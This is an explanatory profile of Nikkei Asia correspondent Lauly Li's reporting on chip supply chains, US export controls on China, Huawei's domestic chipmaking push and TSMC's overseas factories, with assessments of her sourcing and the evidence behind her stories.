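# Lauly Li's Nikkei Asia reporting on chips and AI hardware in the US-China contest

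## Who Lauly Li is and how her reporting is made

Lauly Li is a technology correspondent in Taipei for Nikkei Asia, an English-language business publication headquartered in Tokyo. She covers the supply chain behind chips, servers and consumer electronics. Her articles report which company makes which part, in which country and for whom, and how those arrangements change as the United States and China try to depend less on each other's technology. She shares the byline on most of her known articles with Cheng Ting-Fang, Nikkei Asia's chief tech correspondent.

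Li took the post in March 2018, the year the US-China trade war began, according to *Lauly Li*, a short profile by the Hinrich Foundation, which is behind a trade journalism prize she later won. The profile says she has years of experience with tech supply chains and an extensive network in Greater China. Her beat and Cheng's overlap almost completely. The foundation's *Cheng Ting-Fang* says Cheng covers hardware, chip supply chains and the point where chips meet US-China tension, and Li's profile adds final product assembly. The two were still working together in September 2026, when they covered SEMICON Taiwan, the chip industry's annual trade fair there, with a photojournalist, according to Li's first-person newsletter from Taipei, *No DRAM but plenty of good drama in Asia* (2026). Li also appears on Nikkei Asia's podcast. In *Peeling back the layers of the AI supply chain onion*, she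 and a Tokyo colleague discuss the upstream end of the AI supply chain and the small Japanese companies in it.

### How an AI chip is made, and where the controls apply

Making an AI accelerator, a chip built for training or running AI models, takes several companies. A designer such as Nvidia designs the circuits but has no factory, so it relies on a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. The largest foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan, which makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, as Cheng explained at a September panel in the Society of Publishers in Asia's *Media Insiders Series* (2022). The industry calls each generation of chipmaking technology a process node and names it in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced nodes. For its most advanced nodes, TSMC uses EUV lithography, which prints chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light and requires machines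 that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed it data quickly. Making memory is a separate business; when Cheng spoke, TSMC made no memory chips, and Samsung was the largest company that did. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and its memory into one fast unit. TSMC's version for AI chips is called CoWoS. Finally, an assembler builds these units into an AI server, a computer that holds accelerators with their memory, networking, power and cooling. Every step also depends on suppliers of machines, gases and chemicals, and Cheng said a single chip plant needs thousands of materials.

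Some of these steps are chokepoints because one country or a few firms dominate them, and a buyer who loses access cannot easily go elsewhere. US export controls, which forbid the sale of certain technology abroad or require a licence for it, target these chokepoints. They can cover finished products, such as the most powerful AI processors from Nvidia and AMD, which the US government had told the companies to stop shipping to China shortly before the panel. They can also cover tools. The restrictions Cheng described on equipment for making chips below 14 nanometres keep Chinese foundries from buying what they would need to advance. Other controls apply to particular customers. Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, are both on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of organisations to which companies may sell US technology only under licence.

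Taiwanese companies have to follow these rules too. Their factories depend on American technology, and Cheng said no executive in Taiwan wants to break an export regulation and anger the United States. Many of them also run plants in China. These ties to both countries make them well informed about each side but also give them reasons to be careful about what they tell a reporter.

### From supplier to story

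A large electronics company usually announces a change of plan late, if at all. Its suppliers hear much earlier, because somebody has to reserve capacity, order machines and buy materials before a new line starts production. Li and Cheng's exclusive stories depend largely on knowing enough suppliers to learn of a plan well before the company discloses it.

Cheng told the panel that a reporter has to build relations with an industry and show an interest in how it operates, instead of calling only when she needs a number that could move the market. She described her task as digging into who does business with whom. Taiwan is a good place for this work because Taiwanese, American, Japanese and Singaporean companies all do business with China, so a reporter who cannot get an answer from a Chinese manufacturer may get one from a firm that sells to it.

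The reporters then put the same question to companies at different levels of the supply chain. Suppose an assembler mentions that a customer wants to move some of its production to another country. A component maker may know whether it will have to deliver to a new address, and a machinery supplier may know whether anyone has ordered equipment for the new site. Each sees a different part of the plan, so if their accounts agree, the reporters have more than a rumour. If not, the reporters have to find out which account is mistaken or out of date. They then ask the companies concerned for comment, though the companies often decline. The published story is attributed to people who know of the matter and do not want to be named, because a supplier who talks openly about a customer's plans risks losing that customer.

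Li's reporting does not rely entirely on unnamed sources. In a December 2021 article, she and Cheng traced where the parts of an iPhone 13 came from. Peel (2022), in *Nikkei Asia captures international business reporting prize*, calls this a forensic examination. Li and Cheng found that the phone's supply troubles began before the pandemic, when Chinese tech companies started stockpiling chips in response to US sanctions. According to Cheng, Nikkei Asia has also compared Huawei's investments in chip-related companies before and after the US crackdown. Findings like these are more reliable because another researcher could in principle repeat the work.

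Li and Cheng's knowledge of components can also help them report quickly. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, they and their Seoul colleague Kim Jaewon took less than 36 hours to publish a story on the threat to supplies of neon and other chipmaking gases. The National Press Foundation, a US organisation that trains and honours journalists, linked that speed to what Li and Cheng had learned in 2021 about how iPhones are made and where their parts come from.

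The method has weaknesses because suppliers have interests of their own. A supplier that hopes for orders from a new factory has a motive to talk the project up, and one that sells to both Chinese and American customers has a motive to play down anything that might offend either government. Cheng compared Taiwan's position to a sandwich filling. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, plants in China suddenly received notices against the words "made in Taiwan" on shipments from the island. Comparing several suppliers' accounts helps against one firm's bias, but much less against a bias that the whole industry shares.

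Readers cannot check an unnamed source. They can only wait to see whether the reported event happens, and even that is an imperfect test, because much of what suppliers know concerns intentions. If a company is studying a move out of China in June and drops the idea by December, a June story saying so would have been accurate but a poor guide to where the factories ended up.

Access to China is another problem. Cheng said in 2022 that pandemic rules had kept her from travelling there for trade fairs and meetings, so she was relying on announcements and on sources she had made long before. Some of them would not discuss sensitive matters on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and some also distrusted Microsoft Teams but did not want to install anything else. A contact could move to a job outside her beat, and making new contacts among strangers, over LinkedIn for instance, was extremely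 difficult. The travel ban has since ended, but the wariness about sensitive conversations had causes besides the pandemic. Nikkei Asia colleagues in Beijing, Chongqing, Hong Kong and Singapore have filled part of the gap by contributing to Li and Cheng's larger projects.

Keith Zhai of The Wall Street Journal said at the same panel that reporters outside China mostly talk to each other and to people who think as they do. He also worried that the media, himself included, may make the separation of the two economies worse by writing about it every day. His concern is especially relevant to a beat that covers that separation. Reporters write about suppliers that move production lines far more often than about the many that don't, so readers may conclude that more production has moved than really has.

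The moderator asked Cheng about reports that SMIC had begun mass production at 7 nanometres, a grade that US restrictions were meant to keep out of its reach. The reports went further than the evidence, which was a cryptocurrency chip of that kind found by a consultancy. Cheng accepted that SMIC could probably make such chips by trying out different machines, but she would not call it mass production, since the quality of the output might still be very low. Her distinction is sensible, because a single chip proves that a company can make one but is little evidence of how many it can make or at what cost.

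### What other journalists valued in the work

Prize juries have honoured Li's work repeatedly. In 2019 she was a finalist for the scoop prize of the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA), according to the National Press Foundation's *Lauly Li*. A year later she and Cheng won it for their series "China business connections buckle under U.S. pressure". *Nikkei Asian Review wins 4 top prizes at SOPA awards* (2020), written by Grace Li, a different Li, and using the publication's former name, credits the series with revealing, before anyone else did, that Apple, Microsoft and several other international electronics companies were seeking to move a large part of their manufacturing out of China. The judges called the series "way ahead of the competition" and said it had led the way in identifying a major trend. They were rewarding early detection, which is the main strength of sourcing from suppliers,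 though at the time the companies were only looking to move production.

A package on the unravelling of US-China relations won SOPA's 2020 prize for explanatory reporting. Li and Cheng contributed an article on Huawei's plans to withstand the US clampdown, while other reporters wrote about the wider tech war and Chinese students at American universities. The judges praised the package's depth, organisation and graphics.

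Two of Li and Cheng's features later won medals from the World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA). Their article on the US campaign to cut China out of the tech supply chain won gold in 2021 (Nikkei Asia, 2021). *Nikkei Asia wins five prizes at WAN-IFRA Asia awards* (Peel, 2022) reports a silver for their article on Beijing's efforts to build up secret chipmaking champions. Nikkei Asia did not publish the judges' reasons for either medal, so the medals show little beyond esteem for the work.

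The most informative judges' comments came with the 2022 Hinrich Foundation Award for Distinguished Reporting on Trade, which the National Press Foundation gave for the iPhone article, the story on industrial gases and "The resilience myth", about the difficulty of bringing supply chains home. The judges called decoupling, the separation of the American and Chinese economies, a critical but hazy issue. They credited Li and Cheng with breaking it down into the practical details of actual trading relations, thoroughly enough for business readers. Earlier that year, the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing (SABEW), a US organization, had given Nikkei Asia its general excellence prize for 2021, and its judges singled out the iPhone article's component-by-component examination of the phone, according to Nikkei Asia (2022).

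In 2025 Li and Cheng won the technology prize in the global category from the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA), ahead of a Wall Street Journal entry on China's effort to remove American technology. *The SOPA 2025 Awards for Editorial Excellence* (2025) lists them as the sole recipients for "China's tech industry fights back". The judges called it "a well-reported exploration of China's drive for tech primacy" and also liked the charts. The list links only to an article on Huawei's support for Chinese suppliers, but Nikkei Asia (2025) explained that the series had three parts. One of the others covered China's makers of subsea cables and included exclusive interviews with executives of companies little known abroad. The third covered foldable phones and China's growing hold on the market for advanced screens, which Samsung and LG of South Korea once dominated.

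The SABEW economics award for 2025 is weaker evidence about Li herself. It honoured three stories by three separate teams. Li's story, written with Cheng, described how state-backed laboratories in China help chip suppliers that the United States has blacklisted. The judges commended the entry's "solid reporting and fascinating color", as Nikkei Asia (2026) reported, but they then described a pattern of tariff evasion, which fits the other two stories better.

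None of the juries' published comments describes any attempt to verify what the unnamed sources had said. Juries read the finished articles and can judge whether a story was early and clear and whether its graphics help. They usually can't tell whether it was right until later, when companies make announcements, shipment figures come out and factories are built or not.

Li's known work is reporting, not commentary. The closest she comes to making an argument is in "The resilience myth", which challenged the assumptions behind US and European talk of onshoring, or bringing production inside a country's own borders. Her newsletters are more personal, but the one from October 2026 moves from the trade fair to the popularity of Chinese television dramas. Cheng has been more willing to give opinions in public. At the 2022 panel she doubted whether shutting China off from American technology was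 a good long-term strategy, because the United States might then lose sight of what its competitors were doing. She was speaking for herself, and sharing a byline with her is no reason to attribute the view to Li. Readers also can't tell from a joint article which of the two had the source, so the same caution applies to credit for the reporting.

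## Huawei and Chinese chipmaking under US export controls

The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but American companies could still sell it many chips they made abroad, and Huawei could still design its own chips and have TSMC make them. New rules in May and August 2020 closed those routes by covering chips that foreign factories made with US technology, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Huawei had built up an enormous stockpile by then, but its revenue fell 28.5% in 2021. In early 2023, it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with 240 million in 2019.

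Li and her colleagues reported on what Chinese companies did once foreign suppliers became unavailable or unsafe to rely on. A company turns to a Chinese supplier it would once have considered too weak and gives it orders, and often engineers as well. The supplier improves because it finally has a demanding customer.

### Replacing American parts at YMTC

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Wuhan maker of the flash memory that stores data in phones and servers, began working to replace foreign tools before it had lost any supplier. Cheng and Li (2021) reported in *US-China tech war*, their WAN-IFRA medal-winning feature on chipmaking champions, that YMTC was tracing the origin of everything on its production lines, down to the screws and bearings. The company scored each supplier for geopolitical risk, rated American-made parts the riskiest, and sent engineers to local toolmakers' sites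 to verify the reported origins of their parts. After Wuhan's lockdown ended in April 2020, hundreds of engineers worked three shifts a day on the production campus to replace as many foreign tools as possible.

The effort occupied more than 800 people full-time for two years. CSIS later cited the figure as if it referred to YMTC's campaign alone, but the full text of *US-China tech war*, republished by KrASIA, includes staff from several local suppliers in the count. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many of YMTC's own employees were involved. The suppliers' inclusion shows that toolmakers were gaining experience inside a customer's plant, which they had rarely been able to do before.

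Chinese chipmakers had previously bought the same machines as Samsung and Intel, because a bad tool can ruin a whole production run. "Who would bother to use and try these local-made machines," one manager asked Cheng and Li. The threat of sanctions made local tools more attractive, since a mediocre local machine is better than an American one that may never arrive or be serviced. Another executive described an unwritten rule that local vendors should supply at least 30% of the tools in any new plant. The authorities have since introduced a similar formal rule, requiring a minimum share of domestic equipment before they license construction of a new plant, according to an analyst at the research firm TrendForce quoted by Electronics360.

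Chinese equipment makers soon received more orders. Naura, the country's largest maker of chip equipment, increased its profit by more than 73% in 2020, and an executive at Kingstone, which makes machines for one step of chip production, told Nikkei its capacity for 2021 was fully booked. But YMTC's review also found parts that no Chinese vendor could replace soon, including high-end lenses, precision bearings and vacuum chambers. The company kept building lines with American equipment while it looked for substitutes. A manager at Empyrean, China's biggest maker of chip design software, said asking it to fully replace its American rivals was like asking carmakers to build rockets.

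YMTC had learned where it was vulnerable from two years of auditing, but making machines to remove those weaknesses was much harder, and its preparations did not protect it. After the United States put it on the Entity List in 2022, the company had to abandon its plans for a 232-layer memory chip, though CSIS noted that this might be only temporary.

### Huawei's engineers in its suppliers' plants

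Huawei had to help a much wider range of companies, and it began by investing in them. It took stakes in 20 chip-related firms over about a year and a half, according to KrASIA's *Huawei ramps up chip investment in fight for survival*, a republished Nikkei Asia article. In January 2022, Nikkei Asia's *Huawei bets big on chip packaging to counter U.S. clampdown* reported that Huawei's investment arms had taken or raised stakes in more than 45 domestic tech companies in 2021, about 70% of them in semiconductors.

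Packaging was an attractive place to start because American companies control less of the technology for packaging chips than for making them. Four people told Nikkei Asia that Huawei was working with Quliang Electronics, a little-known company in Fujian province, to test its designs for stacking chips. Huawei was also trying to hire experts from ASE, the Taiwanese company that leads the packaging business, and working with the display maker BOE on a way to assemble chips on large panels instead of round wafers.

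The fullest account, *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*, came almost three years later. The web version on Nikkei Asia has no byline, but a copy in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a discussion on an online defence forum, includes the names of Cheng, Li and their colleague Shunsuke Tabeta and the date 18 December 2024.

Their main example was SJ Semiconductor, a packaging company in Jiangyin. About two years earlier HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design unit, had sent what one executive called an elite task force there to improve the packaging of Huawei's AI chips. By late 2024 SJ could offer a viable alternative to CoWoS, with a peak capacity of roughly a tenth of TSMC's, which is a lot for a company little known outside the industry. That estimate came from unnamed sources and does not show how many packages SJ actually made or how many worked.

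Another Huawei team had spent two years helping SiEn, a chipmaker in Qingdao. SiEn had built two more plants in that time. It was running test production at 14 nanometres and aiming for 7 nanometres next. Huawei had also helped SwaySure, a memory maker in Shenzhen, reach a level similar to that of Nanya, a mid-sized Taiwanese competitor, and SwaySure was exploring high-bandwidth memory. The United States added both companies to the Entity List that month. DIGITIMES's *Huawei's shadow fabs* (2025) also placed SwaySure among three obscure but strategically important Chinese plants, which supports the general account but not the details.

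These companies were at very different stages. SJ had a service to sell, SiEn was testing, and SwaySure was interested in a product it did not yet make. A later teardown of Huawei's Mate 80 phones by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggests that SwaySure was still behind even in ordinary memory. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that the phones contained memory from Samsung and from CXMT, a larger Chinese maker.

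Several industry managers told the reporters that Huawei had hired hundreds of engineers with experience at TSMC, Intel and the American toolmakers Applied Materials and KLA. It sent them to its production partners, where they sat in on technical meetings and helped solve production problems. This may be the investigation's most important finding, because export controls can block machines far more easily than the people who know how to run them. Huawei had also once bought the most advanced parts that TSMC, Sony and others could make, and a former TSMC executive said its move to SMIC was helping Chinese chipmakers gain experience faster. None of the four companies answered Nikkei Asia's requests for comment.

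### Laboratories that can still buy abroad

A company on the Entity List can also use someone else's equipment. Cheng and Li's award-winning 2025 story, which KrASIA republished as *China's state-backed labs provide a lifeline for US-blacklisted chip suppliers*, described how blacklisted firms test new designs and machines at laboratories that often have easier access to foreign technology.

Hubei Yangtze Memory Labs in Wuhan has a pilot line, a small production line for trials, where YMTC's engineers check new chips before mass production. The laboratory describes itself as an independent legal entity, though a government official leads it. Another laboratory in the city helps Chinese toolmakers verify their cutting and etching machines. A toolmaker that can prove its machine works on a pilot line has a much better chance of selling it to a factory. The laboratories therefore help address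 the reluctance among buyers that Cheng and Li found in 2021. In September 2024 China's State Council told major cities and provinces to set up more pilot lines, in chips and many other industries.

Getting foreign technology through Chinese research institutes is becoming harder. An executive at a European maker of measuring equipment told Nikkei Asia that his company might need an export licence for almost everything it sold to them. Some universities are themselves on the Entity List. The share of Chinese research papers with international co-authors fell from over a quarter in 2018 to 7.2% by 2023, according to a study that Cheng and Li cited. A pilot line can prove a design but cannot make chips in commercial quantities.

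### He Tingbo's claim and the chips on sale

He Tingbo has run Huawei's chip development since 2003, when the company gave her an annual budget of $400 million, according to Aaj TV's *Huawei's 'chip queen' etches her name in China's tech folklore* (2026). On the night of the 2019 listing, she wrote to staff that Huawei had spent almost a decade preparing backup chips for an "extreme survival scenario", according to a copy of her letter reported in the Financial Times' *Huawei's big comeback tests limits of US chip controls*. In May 2026, she told a conference in Shanghai that Huawei had found a way around its lack of EUV machines. Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's chip comeback* reported her claim that the breakthrough would make the machines unnecessary.

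Without EUV, a chipmaker has to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which is coarser. It can still make very fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of error. Many analysts thought this method would leave China stuck at about 7 nanometres. Huawei has proposed gaining performance by shortening the time signals take to cross a chip, an approach it calls the Tau Scaling Law. The main technique, LogicFolding, stacks circuits in layers to shorten the wires between them. Huawei expects this to give it the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, according to the South China Morning Post.

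Huawei launched the Mate 90 phones on 1 October. Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, an article in the state-run Global Times, called the Kirin 9050 Pro in the Pro Max model the first mass-produced chip of its kind to integrate logic folding fully. Huawei says the chip has 55% more transistors for its area at the same process node and that its AI unit uses 66% less power, as Levi Li (2026) reported for DIGITIMES in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*. He Tingbo also published a paper in September addressing the concern that stacked circuits would overheat. Her data, which like the other figures come from Huawei, show the folded chip running cooler than its flat predecessor, according to Zhou (2026), in *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed*.

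According to a teardown cited by Downing (2026) in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, the lower of the chip's two layers is mostly cache (fast memory) and circuits that move data in and out. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, was impressed by the results but compared the arrangement to 3D V-Cache, a technique for stacking extra cache that the American company AMD already sells. The phone proves that Huawei can bond two layers of silicon in a commercial product, but it is much weaker evidence that Huawei can split the computing circuits themselves between layers, as the plan for 2031 appears to require.

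The branding adds to the confusion. Chu's article counts every processor in the Mate 90 range, including the Kirin 9030, as a Tau chip, but TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) examined a Kirin 9030 in December 2025, five months before He presented her law.

Huawei has not yet demonstrated the technique for AI chips, and He Tingbo said in Shanghai that it would not be ready for them until 2030. Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, contradicted her larger claim in October when he said that EUV machines remain essential for advanced chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that Yu also confirmed China is developing its own EUV machines. *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China's Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail,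 2026) reports that the chief executive of Zeiss also believes China cannot compete in the long run using DUV, though Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's EUV machines and has an obvious interest in saying so. Stacking looks like a way for China to make progress while it develops those machines. Critics told the Financial Times that Western companies could also stack their more advanced chips and keep their lead.

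### Did the controls slow China down or speed it up?

Cheng, Li and Tabeta concluded in 2024 that the controls had kept China from producing the most advanced chips but had accelerated the replacement of foreign suppliers almost everywhere else.

Martijn Rasser of the research company Datenna made the case for the controls to Nikkei. He said Huawei was clearly struggling and could get only small quantities of good chips, because its yields, the share of chips on each wafer that work, were too low to be economical. He also said controls work better the sooner a government imposes them, because leverage shrinks over time. Rasser had never claimed that the controls would stop China altogether, and in 2021 he told Nikkei that China could build a globally competitive industry, though complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic.

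Antonia Hmaidi of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin agreed that the Chinese approach was uneconomical but thought this mattered less. China has plenty of electricity, so for many uses it can make do with larger, less advanced chips that consume more power. She also expected new packaging and cooling methods that the controls do not cover.

Rasser's view fitted the evidence well at the time. Reports had suggested that Huawei would reach 5 nanometres in 2024, but that December Savov and Wu (2024), in *Huawei's new Mate 70 phone shows its chip advances are stalling*, found that it had not. SMIC improved its process the following year. Ahmad and Wagner found that the newer version, N+3, packs transistors as densely as TSMC's N6, a process several generations old, but is more complex and costs more. Apple's low-power core performs 20% better than the Huawei chip's fastest core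 while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5.

That gap is a serious handicap in a phone, which has a small battery. In a data centre the owner can pay for more electricity and connect more chips, so Hmaidi's argument is stronger there. Huawei has done what she predicted with its CloudMatrix 384, which links hundreds of its AI processors. The company says it has more total computing power than a widely used Nvidia system. But this approach needs more chips for the same result, and China is short of advanced manufacturing capacity. SMIC is expanding, but its output still falls short of demand, according to the Financial Times.

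The early controls also had more gaps than either argument assumes. When the United States listed SMIC in December 2020, it adopted a presumption of denying licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. CSIS explained that factories can use nearly all the same machines to make older chips, so suppliers could truthfully say that their tools were not uniquely required. Washington approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers in about six months. SMIC's success at 7 nanometres is therefore poor evidence that strict controls fail, and it supports Rasser's point about delay.

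The reporters also concluded that the controls sped up substitution, but this claim is too broad because some of their examples come from businesses that Washington had not restricted. They noted that China controls more than 70% of the market for liquid crystal displays, but also that American lawmakers were only then considering limits on display panels. Subsidies and low production costs could explain much of that success. The evidence is better for packaging and chipmaking tools, where Chinese buyers changed suppliers because they had lost access or expected to.

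Even in chipmaking tools, China is far from replacing foreign suppliers. It imported more than $42 billion of chipmaking equipment from Japan between 2020 and 2025 and $35 billion from the Netherlands, according to *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia*. CSIS's industry sources said in 2023 that Chinese toolmakers together could not supply even 10% of the types of advanced equipment a 7-nanometre plant needs. Yang's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* has since reported that China is mass-producing its own DUV tools, which would address one of the hardest gaps. But foreign machines still far outperform local ones, according to *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA.

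China would have tried to build this industry even without US export controls. It set up its state chip fund in 2014, and in 2015 it set a target of making 70% of its own chips by 2025. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts public spending on the effort at about $150 billion. But the money had achieved less than Beijing hoped. In 2020, factories in China met 15.9% of the country's demand for chips, and companies with headquarters there met only 5.9%, according to an IC Insights estimate cited by Cheng and Li. The fund could pay for new Chinese tools, but chipmakers were generally reluctant to risk using them until US sanctions pushed them to. This is the best reason to think that the sanctions accelerated substitution. Thorbecke (2025), a Bloomberg columnist, similarly concluded that China had the goal before the controls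 but intensified its efforts under pressure.

American Affairs, a US policy journal, went further, publishing an argument that the strategy of squeezing chokepoints has failed. Huawei's chairman, Xu Zhijun, has said that the restrictions unintentionally strengthened China's chip industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China's massive semiconductor supply chain* (2026). He has a strong incentive to tell Washington that its policy is counterproductive.

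Without controls, though, China would probably have had better chips. Huawei was among TSMC's first customers at 5 nanometres. ASML was ready to ship EUV machines to China, and SMIC planned to develop its EUV process with European research laboratories, industry sources told CSIS. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (May 2026) put Huawei and its partner SMIC about five years behind TSMC. Some of that gap would exist anyway, since TSMC was well ahead of SMIC before 2019. The controls have most likely widened it, while bringing Chinese suppliers customers sooner.

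### Huawei's share of the AI chip market

The 2024 investigation included an estimate by Haitong Securities, a Chinese brokerage, that Huawei would have 25% of China's market for AI computing that year and Nvidia about 70%. Nikkei Asia did not explain whether Haitong was counting chips, sales revenue or computing power. Nvidia's chips were more powerful, so Huawei's share of the computing power would be smaller than its share of the chips. Any later figure for "Chinese AI chips" would also include Huawei's domestic competitors. In Haitong's estimate, those competitors and all other suppliers together had only about 5% of the market.

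Conditions have since moved in Huawei's favour. China's government has ordered new state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, and changing rules on Nvidia's H20 and H200 have made American supply unreliable. By mid-2026 almost every Chinese maker of AI chips had sold out, a procurement executive told the Financial Times. None of these reports gives a percentage to compare with Haitong's, so they show the direction of the change but not its size. They are also a poor guide to quality, because buyers who must choose a domestic chip add to Huawei's market share whether or not the chip has improved. China's best chips were still at least two generations behind Nvidia's.

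The executive did think sales could lead to progress, because "products improve only when more people start to use them". For now, supply limits sales. Huawei has started to market systems with its newest AI chips in the Middle East and Central Asia, but the shortage at home leaves it with few to export.

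## TSMC's overseas plants and the difficulty of moving chipmaking

Like China, the US, the European Union and Japan want chips that no foreign government can cut off. In 2022 the US Senate approved the $52 billion CHIPS Act, the EU adopted a €45 billion programme, and Japan promised TSMC ¥476 billion ($3.5 billion) towards its first factory there. In *The resilience myth*, a Nikkei Asia cover story published in July 2022, Li and Cheng argued that these subsidies reached only the most visible part of the industry. A government can pay a company to build a chip plant, but no country makes everything the plant needs.

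Li and Cheng based the argument on interviews with more than two dozen senior executives in the United States, the EU, Taiwan and Japan over five months. Many spoke on the record, unlike the sources for most of the pair's exclusives. But most had a stake in the question, because they worked for companies that sell across borders and would have to pay for duplicate plants if every region wanted its own. Bertrand Loy, chief executive of the American materials company Entegris, told Nikkei Asia that his company could not afford to make every product in every country. The executives are therefore more reliable on how hard the parts are to make than on whether governments should try to bring production home.

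The article's broadest evidence came from Boston Consulting Group, which counted at least 50 chokepoints in the chip supply chain, defined as items for which a single country or region accounts for 65% or more of the supply. The United States dominates chip design software and at least 23 types of essential equipment. Japan leads in wafers and in photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits, and Europe leads in industrial gases. The regions can therefore hurt one another. However, the 65% threshold measures only supply concentration, and some concentrated items are much easier to replace than others.

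### From a chip plant back to a mine

In June 2022 TSMC sent a team to Japan to find out why its equipment suppliers could not deliver on time. Screen Semiconductor Solutions, which makes machines for cleaning wafers, said it could not get enough valves, tubes, pumps and special plastic containers. An executive at one of TSMC's Taiwanese suppliers had the same trouble with valves and tubes ordered more than a year earlier: "The box might contain only 10 pieces out of a 100-piece order."

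These parts carry corrosive chemicals and ultrapure water through the plant and its machines. They must not shed particles, because even slight contamination can ruin an advanced chip. Nikkei Asia found only a few qualified makers of the valves, including CKD and Advance Electric in Japan and Entegris in the United States. Some of the parts also have military uses, so a new manufacturer has to deal with export licensing as well as the chipmakers' tests.

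The valve makers need plastics called fluoropolymers, which resist the chemicals. Only Chemours of the United States and Daikin of Japan supply one of these plastics, PFA. Fluoropolymers are made from the mineral fluorspar, and China produces nearly 60% of the world's output. A plant that the US government subsidises to reduce its dependence on Asia can therefore still depend on a Chinese mineral, through the valves that other companies buy for its machines.

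Shortages further up the supply chain take longer to fix. A Daikin executive said that a chip plant takes several years to build and a chemical plant takes even longer, because of environmental assessments and rules on handling chemicals. Simon Wu, president of the Taiwanese supplier San Fu Chemical, pointed out that companies cannot move mines closer to their plants.

Fluorspar, the Chinese mineral, is the most alarming part of this example but may not be the hardest to replace. China's share falls short of BCG's threshold, and Mexico, Mongolia and South Africa also mine it. PFA is harder to replace because processing it takes extensive know-how and no competitor is in sight, but both of its makers are in countries friendly to TSMC. The ultra-clean valves on chipmakers' gas cylinders are a better example of a part with no ready substitute. Rotarex, a Luxembourg company, controls close to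 80% of the market for them and makes them only in Luxembourg. Executives estimated that a new competitor would need 10 to 20 years to win certification from the various governments.

### The neon warning

Li and Cheng's February 2022 story on industrial gases had already described a chokepoint under attack. Many lithography machines use neon in their lasers, and the story put Ukraine's share of the world supply at 70%, according to the National Press Foundation. USITC, the US government's trade commission, put it at about half, while AmCham Taiwan's *Will the War in Ukraine Impact Noble Gas Supplies?* (2022) gave Russia and Ukraine together around 30%. Some of these figures may cover all neon and others only the very pure grade that chipmakers use. Under BCG's definition, Ukrainian neon would count as a chokepoint at 70% of world supply but not at 50%.

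The reporters were right about the danger to supply. Within about two weeks of the invasion, Ukraine's two leading neon producers had stopped work, according to TechCentral's *Neon gas crisis threatens world's chip supplies* (2022). But chip plants kept running. TSMC had found other suppliers, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Jeong's *Semiconductor Industry Secures Key Raw Materials in Advance Amid 'Russian Airstrike Impact'*. Taiwan's chipmakers had reportedly begun to diversify their purchases around 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. They still faced higher prices and delays in getting the gases.

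A count of chokepoints groups together supplies that take very different amounts of time to replace. A chipmaker has to test gas from a new source before using it, which takes 3 to 18 months, according to USITC. A company can get through that wait by starting early and keeping some stock, but those steps would not be enough if it lost access to Zeiss's mirrors for EUV machines. Several executives told Nikkei Asia that another optical partner for ASML would need at least five to ten years of joint development to get even initial results.

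### Building in Arizona

TSMC chose Phoenix for its first advanced American plant in 2020, with a budget of $12 billion. By late 2025 the plan had grown to $165 billion and at least eight facilities for chipmaking, packaging and research, according to Nikkei Asia's *Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona*. The feature has no writer's byline, but it credits Yifan Yu with additional reporting and Cheng with many of the photographs. These credits suggest that Cheng visited the site, but they are not evidence that Li worked on the story.

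Many of the early difficulties had little to do with making chips. Phoenix had never hosted a plant of this kind (Intel's nearby factories are in another city's jurisdiction), so many of the rules for building one did not exist. TSMC spent about $35 million on specialists to help it draft them with local officials. "In the end, we worked together to create about 18,000 rules," said C.C. Wei, its chief executive.

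United Integrated Services (UIS), a Taiwanese company that builds chip facilities for TSMC, had to learn American procedures as it went. Thomas Liu, a project manager there, expected an electrical inspection of a small area to take a day. It took three months, partly because neither the builders nor the officials were sure what the inspection should cover. C.M. Lai, who runs UIS's American business, said the company had also underestimated its operating costs, how long permits would take and how detailed the blueprints had to be. He concluded that a company can't simply copy what works at home.

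The suppliers had a harder decision than TSMC because they had to invest years before they could sell anything. Chemicals for chipmaking can need up to 12 months of extra testing after a factory is ready to produce them. Several chemical companies, including LCY of Taiwan and Solvay of Belgium, paused their American projects at one point because of rising costs and a shortage of workers. Profits fell sharply at UIS and another builder, Marketech.

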